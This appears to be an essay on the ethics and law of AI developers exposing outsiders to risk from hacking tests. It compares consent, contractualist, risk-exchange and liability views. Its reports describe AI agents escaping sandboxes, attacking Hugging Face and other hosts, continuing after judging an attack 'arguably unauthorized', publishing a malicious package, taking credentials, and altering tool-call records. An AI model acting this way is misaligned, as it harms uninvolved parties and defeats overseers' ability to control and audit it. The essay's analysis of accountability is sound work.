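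Hume's point about freedom is weaker here, since giving up a chatbot is much easier than emigrating. But the appeal still fails, because someone who stops using ChatGPT is no less exposed to OpenAI's tests, and someone who never used it was exposed all along. Users also didn't know before July 2026 that such tests could reach strangers, and on Hyams's account an act isn't consent unless the person knows what it will count as agreeing to. A customer who reads the news and keeps paying has at most accepted some risk to herself, and she can't accept it for her neighbour.

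Consent might instead be collective. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that four advocacy groups have asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, from developing new models. The director of one group wants development frozen until someone can control the technology and Americans have "a say and a stake" in its future. The groups don't claim that the public has voted for this, and MIRI's signatories speak only for themselves. Opinion polls reach a wider range of people, but answering a pollster isn't agreeing to anything. An elected legislature that passed a law would have a better claim to consent for the public, though the law would also bind those who voted against it. The legislature also couldn't consent for a company in Australia whose server an American test happened to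 reach.

Heavy use of AI products may be evidence that people value them, and perhaps that they would accept some risk if asked. But that would be *hypothetical consent*, agreement that people would give under stated conditions, and a developer that relies on it has to explain why people would accept the terms.

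## The view that a fair share of risks and benefits can replace agreement

A developer that can't get every outsider's agreement may still be able to justify a risk. Three main accounts describe what it would have to show. *Cost-benefit reasoning* requires the total benefit to exceed the total expected harm. *Contractualism* requires the developer to act on a rule that nobody affected could reasonably reject. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks whether there is a fair *exchange of risks*, in which people bear risks under a practice that also serves them. On all three accounts, a developer may sometimes go ahead without any outsider's agreement.

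### Three experiments with the same expected loss

An invented example shows where the accounts disagree. Ten thousand companies host data on the internet, and a developer is considering three experiments. Each would yield security findings worth $20 to every company, or $200,000 in total. Each also has an expected loss of $100,000, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability.

In the *named-host* experiment, one host is certain to lose $100,000, and everybody knows beforehand who it is. In the *scattered* experiment, each of the 10,000 hosts has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of losing that amount. In the *common-failure* experiment, a component that all the hosts use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, which would make every host lose $100,000 at once, for a total of $1 billion.

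| Experiment | Expected loss for each host | Chance that anyone loses | Total loss if anyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named host | $100,000 for one host, nothing for the rest | 100% | $100,000 |
| Scattered | $10 | 63% | Usually $100,000 to $300,000 |
| Common failure | $10 | 0.01% | $1 billion |

### Adding up costs and benefits

By cost-benefit reasoning, the developer may run any of the three experiments, because $200,000 is more than $100,000, and has no reason to prefer one to another. Hansson notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that professional risk analysts usually reason this way.

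The usual argument for the method is that it works out best in the long run. Suppose that compulsory seat belts would cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. Because there are so many journeys, luck evens out and about 100 more people will survive each year. Similarly, if the developer ran the scattered experiment 1,000 times, the losses would usually total between $94 million and $106 million. After 1,000 runs of the common-failure experiment, however, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no loss and a 10 per cent chance of losing at least $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million either way, but a series of common-failure experiments could never lose that amount. Hansson accepts the long-run argument only where luck has enough chances to even out.

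Many people would also take special care to avoid a disaster. They might prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do, even though the second risk involves half as many expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) includes the criticism that the expected-value rule forbids this preference. An economist can partly accommodate it by counting the further losses a disaster causes. If all 10,000 hosts failed at once, their customers would have nowhere to move and their insurers might collapse, so the true cost would exceed $1 billion.

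A more serious problem is that adding up risks and benefits ignores who gains and who loses. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only competent repairman, the repairman will fix the leak but has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. If the manager releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, or ten expected deaths in total. The rule requires the manager to send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him.

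Some people will disagree because ten lives are at stake. The named host's complaint is clearer, since it loses $100,000 only so that each host can gain $20. A company may sensibly spend $100,000 of its own money to earn $200,000, but here one company pays and the others collect nearly all the benefit. The others could compensate it, but the rule doesn't require them to.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

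Contractualists try to prevent this by considering each person's objection separately. T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher who developed the theory, holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In one of his cases, which Steuwer (2021) discusses in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, a worker named Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. We should still rescue him, because no single viewer's annoyance comes close to his pain, and nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance.

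The named host is in Jones's position. If we assume for simplicity that a dollar matters equally to everyone, its objection to the experiment is worth almost $100,000, while any other host would lose only $20 if the developer cancelled. The named-host experiment is therefore wrong. For the scattered and common-failure experiments, the answer depends on whether we look at each host's prospects beforehand (*ex ante* contractualism) or at the losses of those that turn out to be harmed (*ex post* contractualism).

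### Judging by prospects

Johann Frick defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Rüger explains it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.

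Suppose Ann were the only child, and life with a paralysed leg were four-fifths as good as life in full health. The riskier vaccine would be better for her, with an expected value of 9.99 out of 10, against 8 for the safer one. The same is true of every other child, so we should choose the riskier vaccine, although about 1,000 children will probably die. We can tell every family that we did what was best for their child on the information we had. By this reasoning, both the scattered and the common-failure experiments are permissible, because each host's expected gain is $20 and expected loss is $10.

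Rüger's best objection involves 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain makes us choose where he will shoot. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the other 25, which are made of thick glass, the splinters will permanently but slightly disfigure the people in them. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her.

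But suppose the boxes are opaque, so each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, shooting at the ordinary box gives every hostage a higher expected value, 9.62 rather than 9.52. On the ex ante view, we should let one person die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury, merely because we can't see who that person is.

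Hacking tests may well have hidden victims of this kind. Perhaps one of the 10,000 hosts runs outdated software that an agent is certain to get through. Checking would then replace 10,000 hosts' objections worth $10 each with one host's objection worth $100,000. Frick would presumably require the check if it were easy, since he excuses ignorance only where finding out is impossible or too burdensome. But strangers might also object to having their systems scanned for weaknesses.

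Steuwer's correction is that only real chance, such as the fall of a ball on a truly random roulette wheel, weakens an objection. The host with the outdated software therefore has the full objection, whether or not anyone knows its name. On his view, the scattered experiment is permissible if its odds come from chance in the world, and wrong if they only reflect the developer's ignorance. This seems right about the outdated software, though a developer would often struggle to tell which kind of odds it faced. Rüger doubts that real chances exist.

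Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, adds that a view based on prospects can't explain why victims should be compensated for the harm they suffer rather than only for the risk. On such a view, paying every host $10 in the scattered experiment might seem to be enough, even for a host that had lost $100,000. He calls this the callousness objection.

### Judging by the losses that occur

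Scanlon originally favoured the ex post version, though Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick. The case for this version is that a host that loses $100,000 has really lost it, however good its odds were. The whole loss also falls on a single victim, whereas the viewers' annoyance is spread across many people. The ex post version also protects the person in the opaque box.

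Defenders of this view have to explain how it applies when nobody knows whether there will be a victim. The obvious answer is to multiply the worst-off host's loss by the chance that it occurs. In the scattered experiment, that is 63 per cent of $100,000, or about $63,000, which far exceeds anyone's $20. In the common-failure experiment, it is 0.01 per cent of $100,000, or $10, which is less than the $20. The view was meant to protect victims, but on this calculation it forbids the experiment that would probably hurt one or two hosts and permits the one that might ruin all 10,000.

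Steuwer makes this point with the example of a gas that has a one in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. A defender who adds the 10,000 objections of $10 together to reach $100,000 would also have to add up the football viewers' annoyance, which would mean leaving Jones on the floor.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. The hosts in the common-failure experiment would then have an objection even if nothing failed, but each would still object only to a 1 in 10,000 chance.

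### Fried's charge

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, thinks both versions fail for the same reason. She argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) that almost everything useful puts somebody at risk, so any workable rule has to weigh serious losses for a few people against small benefits for many, which is what contractualists set out to avoid.

If people choose rules by their prospects, each will prefer the rule with the best expected result for herself. When everyone faces similar odds, that is also roughly the rule with the best total result. The example supports Fried's argument. Each host's expected net gain from the scattered experiment is the total net gain of $100,000 divided by 10,000 hosts, or $10, so a contractualist who assesses the experiment host by host is doing a cost-benefit analysis.

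If people know how things will turn out for them, somebody can veto almost anything. A flu vaccine that kills one person in a million will probably kill about ten if ten million people take it, and each of those ten would object if they could look ahead. Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", a phrase from the philosopher John Broome. Scanlon tried to avoid it by allowing risky projects whose builders take adequate precautions. But precautions cost money, and Fried doubts that anyone can say how much precaution is adequate without adding up the harms and benefits to everyone.

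Other contractualists count a harm in full only when it is certain to happen to someone in particular. Fried replies that no harm is certain beforehand, since even a loaded gun may misfire. She also discusses Sophia Reibetanz's case of a hundred workers in a field with an unexploded mine. One person can disarm it, but he will certainly catch pneumonia if he does. If he doesn't, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has a 1 in 100 chance of being the victim, so each worker's objection counts for only a tenth as much as his, and the approach allows him to leave the mine armed. Even supporters of the approach find this result unacceptable.

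Fried's charge is strongest where people share risks and benefits evenly. She accepts that judging by prospects gives different results when some people face worse odds than others, but regards such cases as exceptions, at least for bodily harm. In AI testing they may be the norm. Suppose the $200,000 goes to the developer's million shareholders, at 20 cents each, instead of to the hosts. The total is the same, so cost-benefit reasoning still permits all three experiments. But each host in the scattered experiment has an expected loss of $10 and gets nothing in return. Its objection outweighs any shareholder's, so contractualism forbids the experiment.

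This view may forbid too much. By the same reasoning, residents who never order anything could stop a delivery van from using their street if the small risk to each of them outweighed the few cents each customer saved.

### Exchanging risks

Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when we may override it. If every single risk had to benefit the person who bore it, a resident could forbid strangers to drive through her town. But Hansson points out that she also benefits from traffic, and that she may drive too and expose the strangers to the same danger.

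The risks can differ in kind. A person may live near a factory that makes something she never uses, while people elsewhere live beside a factory whose products she buys. Hansson also requires fairness, because a system can benefit everyone and still be unjust. For example, a lower class might do all the dangerous work and end up only slightly better off than if it lived outside society. He concludes that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

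Under this rule, the odds alone don't determine whether the three experiments are fair. The named-host experiment is unfair if the developer always picks the same victim, but it could be fair if the hosts took turns. After 10,000 rounds, each host would have lost $100,000 once and gained $200,000 in $20 payments. The scattered experiment is fair if the hosts actually receive their $20 and no better arrangement is available. The common-failure experiment divides the risk equally, but a loss of $1 billion might put so many hosts out of business that the practice could never repay them.

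This rule depends heavily on what counts as "fair", and Hansson calls it preliminary. A deeper difficulty is that nobody has asked people whether they want to join the exchange. Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. He denied that someone who has sometimes enjoyed listening must therefore give up a day when their turn comes. A defender of exchange can reply that we can't opt out of road traffic or the internet, so we can only ask that the system be fair. This reply is less convincing for AI tests with a route to the internet, because the internet would work well without them.

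### What outsiders get from AI research

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), Hansson suggests first asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. An ordinary driver has all three roles. In July 2026 OpenAI did too, since it decided, stood to benefit and was exposed to the agents that later attacked its own network. Hugging Face was exposed and may have shared in the benefits, but it had no part in the decision.

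Developers gain a great deal from testing, because they learn what their models can do, which helps them decide what to release, and they collect the revenue. A defender would also count the benefits of AI research as a whole, including those to outsiders who use its products. But outsiders could have most of these benefits if developers ran the same tests on sealed machines. It is hard to call a system fair if it leaves people with a risk that the developer could easily remove.

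If tests lead to better safeguards, outsiders also gain some protection from criminals. Whether this makes them better off depends on the alternative. If other companies will build dangerous models anyway, a host is probably safer when developers test theirs. But compared with a world in which nobody built such models, the tests only reduce a danger the developers created, which isn't a favour to outsiders.

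Outsiders don't impose comparable risks in return. Hugging Face doesn't run hacking agents that might escape into OpenAI's network, and OpenAI would presumably object if it did. Outsiders who publish software do expose other people to its bugs, and an AI developer could argue that its tests belong to this wider exchange of risks. But a programmer who publishes a bug has not set a program to break into things. The exchange looks fairest among AI companies, which run similar tests and could suffer from one another's accidents, so it might justify OpenAI in exposing Anthropic to a risk but not in exposing Services Australia.

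Benefits that arrive later are worth less to the people exposed now. If findings worth $20 have only a 50% chance of reaching a host, they are worth $10 to it, which only cancels its expected loss of $10. A small company that goes bankrupt after a break-in will never receive the findings.

Benefits may also go to other people, such as patients who need a new drug. Cost-benefit reasoning counts these benefits in full. Under Hansson's rule, they can't justify the risk to a host unless the host gets a fair return from the same system. That return might come from medicines or products whose risks other people bore, but the developer would have to show that the host receives it rather than assume so.

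Developers could improve the exchange by giving outsiders free defensive tools or sharing what their tests reveal. Hugging Face's chief executive in effect sought such a share when he asked OpenAI for computing power to build cyber defences. This would probably have helped large hosts with security teams most and owners of small websites least.

### Whether hypothetical consent is consent

Some defenders of these accounts appeal to hypothetical consent, saying that outsiders *would* agree to a fair risk. Whether outsiders would agree depends largely on the conditions one imagines. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it or how likely each position was. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi assumed they would have an equal chance of being anyone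 and would choose the rules with the highest expected benefit.

Harsanyi and Rawls were not writing about break-ins, but their ways of choosing can be applied to the 10,000 hosts. Hosts choosing Harsanyi's way would accept all three experiments, because each would gain $20 for an expected loss of $10. This is true even in the named-host experiment, since any of them might turn out to be the named host. Hosts choosing Rawls's way would reject all three, because in each experiment the worst-off host loses $100,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that imagining that we don't know who we are gives us no new tools for judging real risks. Hansson adds that if the imagined people agree only because they all follow the same decision rule, the rule settles the matter, not their agreement.

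Critics also deny that hypothetical agreement is consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. A colleague has no right to take your car without asking, even if you would have lent it to her. On Hyams's account consent is an act, so people who merely would have agreed have not consented.

Contractualists can accept this. Steuwer stresses that their theory asks whether an act is *justifiable* to each person, not whether anyone has actually justified it to them. Imagining everyone's agreement is a way to check the reasons for a risk from every position, including the worst. A developer could learn from this, since it would otherwise see the risk mainly from its own position. But a person can have good reason to accept a risk without having accepted it.

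Hypothetical consent is most convincing when asking is impossible, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious patient. They do what she would probably want, and she can speak for herself when she wakes. A developer may not be able to contact every outsider before a test, but it could ask a sample. If 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen hosts accepted the terms of the scattered experiment, the developer would have good evidence that about 9,000 of the 10,000 would agree and about 1,000 would refuse.

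## The view that developers may take the risk if they pay for the harm

On this view, a developer that expects 1,000 hosts to refuse may still run its test if it promises to pay any host it harms and courts can enforce that promise. The argument is mainly about incentives. When outsiders bear the losses from an escape, a developer can profit from a test that does more harm than good. If it must pay for all the harm, it will run only tests that are worth more to it than the losses it expects them to cause, so nobody else has to study its plans or estimate its risks.

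### Permission in return for compensation

Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* sets out Nozick's proposal linking permission to compensation. Suppose a developer wants to run a test that puts a host at risk. Under this proposal, the host has a right not to be put at risk, however small the risk, so the developer normally needs its consent. But the developer may go ahead without consent if it commits beforehand to compensate the host fully for any harm, leaving the host no worse off than it would have been without the test.

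This prevents owners from holding out for a larger payment. A developer can make the same promise to 9,000 owners without knowing who they are, and none of them can block the test.

Nozick did not want to permit every harmful act just because the person responsible pays for the harm. He observed that people fear some injuries even when they know they will be compensated. If anyone could lawfully break your arm by paying you a fixed sum, you would worry about it even if nobody ever did, and whoever broke a neighbour's arm would owe you nothing for the worry. The staff of a clinic that keeps patient records on a rented server might likewise fear developers' hacking tests.

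Hayenhjelm doubts that compensation gives permission. If "no worse off" refers to the victim's welfare, a wrong that doesn't reduce that welfare requires no compensation. For example, a break-in caused by a developer might prompt a company to fix a weakness that criminals would have used a month later. Because the company has gained, the developer owes it nothing under this rule and may do the same again. Hayenhjelm adds that such a rule would let people exploit the very poor as long as they fed and housed them.

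The promise to pay might instead justify imposing the risk because the victim would not mind being harmed and then paid. This again relies on hypothetical consent, which Hayenhjelm argues even perfect knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't turn into real consent. Even if a voter prefers the only candidate whose policies she has read, nobody may cast her vote for her, because it is up to her to decide when she knows enough.

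Payment also does not undo the wrong. A thief who replaces the bicycle he stole has still violated the owner's right to it. A bully who paid his victims in full after every beating would comply with Nozick's scheme. The philosopher Peter Railton complained that under this scheme compensation becomes merely a price for pursuing one's own ends.

Hayenhjelm thinks compensation can repair a wrong afterwards if it shows that the wrongdoer regrets the act and intends not to repeat it. A developer can't offer such compensation in advance, because it can't sincerely regret a test it is about to start. She concludes that compensation cannot justify a risk that violates someone's rights. It can still make an agreed risk fairer, for instance when people receive payment for living beside a nuclear plant that the whole country has accepted.

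Her conclusion depends on people having a right against risk, which some philosophers deny. It also doesn't refute the argument about incentives, since a charge can discourage bad risks whether or not it makes the risks developers still take permissible. How well it discourages them depends on which losses the law makes developers pay for.

### Paying only for carelessness

Most accident claims fall under the law of negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A person must take a precaution if

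B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss.

Suppose a hacking test has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $20 million break-in, and better isolation would cost $50,000 and cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. The isolation would prevent an expected loss of $180,000 (0.9 per cent of $20 million), so a developer that omits it is negligent. A developer that pays for it still exposes outsiders to an expected loss of $20,000. If an agent breaks in anyway, the victim recovers no damages, because the developer took reasonable care.

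Under *strict liability*, a developer must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, so it would also bear that $20,000 expected loss. If a test were worth $60,000 to the developer, it would run the test under a negligence rule, because the isolation costs only $50,000. It would cancel the test under strict liability, because the isolation and the expected loss total $70,000. Strict liability therefore affects how many tests a developer runs as well as how carefully it runs them.

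A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* (2026) argued that a negligence rule can discourage companies from gathering evidence of danger, because a victim could later use it to prove that the companies were careless.

Negligence might be enough for some of the 2026 cases. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in May, so a claimant could argue that the company should have expected another escape in July. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that the next organisation in this position will find it harder to say it could not have foreseen the consequences. The hardest case for a victim is one in which a careful developer tested the sandbox and the AI escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

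### Reservoirs and wild animals

The classic source of strict liability is the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill. They failed to seal some old mine shafts beneath it, and the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in 1868 the House of Lords held him liable. Under the rule in that case, someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. The Lords limited this rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

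The rule seems to suit a hacking agent in a sandbox. Rylands could not excuse himself by blaming his contractors, and Anthropic likewise could not excuse itself by telling a hacked company that Irregular had built the test. But English judges have since narrowed the rule. The House of Lords held in 2003 that it protects rights in land and applies only to exceptional dangers, so a claim by a company that lost data from a rented server would probably fail.

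American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for recognising them, and they point in different directions for a hacking test:

- *A high degree of risk.* Known intrusions in Anthropic's tests were rare per run, which is less reassuring for a programme of many thousands of runs.
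- *Harm that is likely to be great.* This depends on the model and on what it can reach.
- *A risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate.* Developers could answer that tests on disconnected machines are safe.
- *An activity that is not in common usage.* Few organisations test advanced models for hacking skill with the safeguards off.
- *An unsuitable place.* Judges had explosives in a city in mind, and a test with a route to the internet has every connected system as a neighbour.
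- *Danger that outweighs the activity's value to the community.* Developers would point to the defences that their tests make possible.

Whether a developer should be strictly liable depends largely on whether care can eliminate the risk. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable for a leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful handling would have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore enough. A developer could make the same argument about its tests. The argument would be weak if the machine had a live connection, since leaving the connection open would look careless. If an agent escaped from a sandbox built with all reasonable care, the escape would be evidence that care does not eliminate the risk.

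A victim would have more difficulty under the third Restatement, which requires a highly significant risk of *physical* harm. Physical harm means injury to people or damage to tangible property, so copying a database would not obviously count.

Another model is the law on animals, which Hindustan Times' *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* applied to the July disclosures. Someone who keeps a tiger must generally pay if it escapes and injures a neighbour, however good the cage was. Traditionally, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew or should have known that that particular dog was dangerous, although many American states now hold owners liable for a first bite. Farmers whose cattle wander onto a neighbour's land commonly have to pay for the damage even without proof of fault.

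Under the traditional dog rule, a developer might avoid liability the first time a model broke out but not the second. OpenAI would have struggled to avoid liability this way in July. Under the tiger rule, the model's record would not matter, because the developer would be liable for choosing to keep something dangerous.

One participant in the forum debate objected that an AI is a machine, and we do not apply strict liability to machines that malfunction. This overlooks product liability, under which sellers can be strictly liable for defective goods, though OpenAI never sold the prototype that led the attack. Another participant replied that nobody asks a tractor to plant seeds and then finds that it has broken into the neighbour's shed to steal some. An agent seems more like an animal in this respect, because it can do damage by pursuing a goal in a way its keeper did not choose, even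 when it has not malfunctioned.

### Hacking that no human intended

The criminal law on hacking fits these events badly because it depends on finding a guilty person. Rune Kvist, head of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI firms, told Hindustan Times that American law relies on intention. If no human meant to hack anyone, no crime can have happened, yet harm clearly occurred. He called the contradiction "unacceptable".

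Mishcon de Reya find the same gap in Britain, where the basic offence requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. They ask whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real-world cyber harm. A more serious British offence already covers recklessness about impairing a computer. But both offences require the person to know that the act is unauthorised, and a tester who carelessly believes that the sandbox is sealed does not know that.

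The forum post proposed closing the gap by asking whether the *AI* had the required intention, and then treating the company as if it had acted. A critic replied that when a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the stitches, but it would be absurd to treat him as if he had bitten the victim on purpose. Others pointed out that if a human employee had attacked Hugging Face, prosecutors would probably not have charged OpenAI either. But they could have charged the employee, who would also have lost access to the company's computers.

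Judging the model's state of mind would also treat similar victims differently. One of OpenAI's agents called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while Claude published its malicious package after concluding that the internet was not real. Under the forum's proposal, OpenAI might be guilty and Anthropic innocent, even though Claude took a security company's credentials. Strict liability avoids the question of the model's state of mind because it applies regardless of anyone's intention.

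Kvist added that victims' ability to sue is also limited. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue and counts the cost of responding to a break-in as a loss, but the claim requires that someone gained access intentionally. A negligence claim does not require intention, but American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income, and the California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. Hugging Face could try to argue that its compromised servers were damaged property, but a company that had lost only the confidentiality of its data would have a weaker case.

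### What victims and governments have asked for

Hugging Face chose not to sue. After meeting OpenAI's executives, Delangue publicly asked on 25 July for the computing power and for the release of the agents' execution traces, so that researchers could study every step of the attack. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. It noted that paying would set a price for a kind of accident likely to happen again. Supporters of liability want such a price, but it also gives a developer a reason to refuse to pay.

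By Hayenhjelm's standard, such a payment could have done more than cover a loss, but only if OpenAI had also made a real change in how it tested its models. Giving defenders computing power would have been a way to address the consequences of the wrong, and publishing the traces would have helped to prevent another.

The direct loss may have been modest. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently linked to hacking benchmarks. Some participants in the forum debate thought the company had suffered no meaningful harm to sue over. Another replied that it could claim the cost of cleaning up, but that technical firms prefer to stay on good terms so that others keep sharing information with them. If that is right, the companies best able to sue have a reason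 not to, and developers will pay for only part of the harm they cause.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit that the agents had not attacked, brought the first lawsuit, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's argument that OpenAI had known its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. This claim could matter a great deal, because California's computer crime statute, on which LASST relies, mostly punishes people who act knowingly. LASST also made the economic case for liability, calling it unfair for OpenAI to keep "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

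LASST is suing for an order that would bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems and make the company change its practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The suit would not make OpenAI pay Hugging Face, which is not a party to it. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

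Florida's attorney general then asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had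 identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California's suit treats the testing as a *public nuisance*, a wrong against the community, so it does not depend on any one victim's loss. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state seeks an injunction, the return of money or property gained unfairly, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation proved. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes as one violation, together the defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties. A court could count many more violations, but civil penalties go to the government, and surrendering profits would probably cost OpenAI far more. In November no court had yet ruled on the allegations, and no payment by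 OpenAI or Anthropic to an outside organisation for its losses was publicly known.

### Harm greater than the developer's wealth

Liability gives a developer too little reason for care when the possible harm exceeds everything it owns. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion plans an experiment that would earn it $3 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can't pay more than it has, so it can expect to pay at most $0.5 billion. The firm gains by going ahead, while the world as a whole, including the firm, can expect to lose $7 billion. Spending $2 billion on a precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile for the world, but the firm's shareholders would refuse because it would save them at most $0.5 billion in expected damages.

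Gabriel Weil of the Institute for Law and AI proposes strict liability for such cases, modeled on the rule for keeping wild animals, as Hindustan Times mentions. He would add *punitive damages*, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe too large to insure.

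In the example, suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance of a near miss, in which agents escape but do damage that the firm can afford. Ordinary liability leaves $9.5 billion of the expected loss uncharged. To make up the difference, a court would have to add this amount to the compensation after a near miss:

$9.5 billion ÷ 0.5 = $19 billion.

The firm's expected liability is now the full $10 billion, and it would owe most of that while it can still pay. But the method works only if near misses tend to come before catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were 10 per cent, the award would have to be $95 billion, almost twice what the firm is worth.

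The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If it put the figure at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the award would fall from $19 billion to $1.9 billion. Liability was attractive partly because nobody outside the company would have to make such estimates beforehand. Weil's scheme would still require a judge to make them after an accident, though the judge would have a real event to study.

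American constitutional law might not allow awards of this size. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If a near miss cost its victim $5 million, that ratio would limit the punitive award to about $45 million. Weil's supporters can cite a 1993 case in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But $19 billion for a $5 million loss would be a ratio of 3,800 to one.

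### Victims who cannot collect

Many victims never make a claim because they don't know they have one. If only one victim in four finds out, a developer pays for a quarter of the harm. A court could restore the developer's incentive to avoid harm by awarding each claimant four times her loss, which might satisfy an economist. But the other three-quarters of victims would still get nothing, so this wouldn't meet Nozick's condition that the developer compensate each person it harms.

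Strict liability could make the discovery of harm rarer. When Anthropic searched its own records in July, it found affected companies that had noticed nothing. Under strict liability, it would have had to pay the victims it found. The forum commenter's worry about negligence and evidence therefore also applies to evidence of past harm. Strict liability would probably need a legal duty to search the records and notify victims, and much larger payments from developers that hid what they found.

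A victim who does find out may be unable to prove the cause, since the best evidence is on the developer's computers and the agents can alter it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites the METR and Redwood investigation's finding that agents altered what their tool calls returned in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. The usual reply is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer is liable unless it shows that its test did not cause the harm.

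Hua and colleagues built a working version of this for customers of AI agents. A company that provides an agent promises something specific, for example that the agent will email only people on a list, and deposits money that it can't quietly take back. Software records the agent's actions and gives the customer signed fingerprints of the record, which expose any later change. A customer who suspects a breach can file a claim, but she must also put down a deposit, which is meant to discourage false claims. The company then has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the customer wins automatically.

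In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected violations in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained them, and in 79.8 per cent after changes that made agents record permissions more clearly. It wrongly reported a violation in about 7 per cent of compliant cases. It handles only rules that a program can check, and only people registered for a session can claim, so a stranger whose server an agent attacked would get nothing from it. Customers have an extra reason to want the system because, as Hua and colleagues note, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit what the companies owe a customer to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. That limit should not apply to a stranger, who has not signed the contract.

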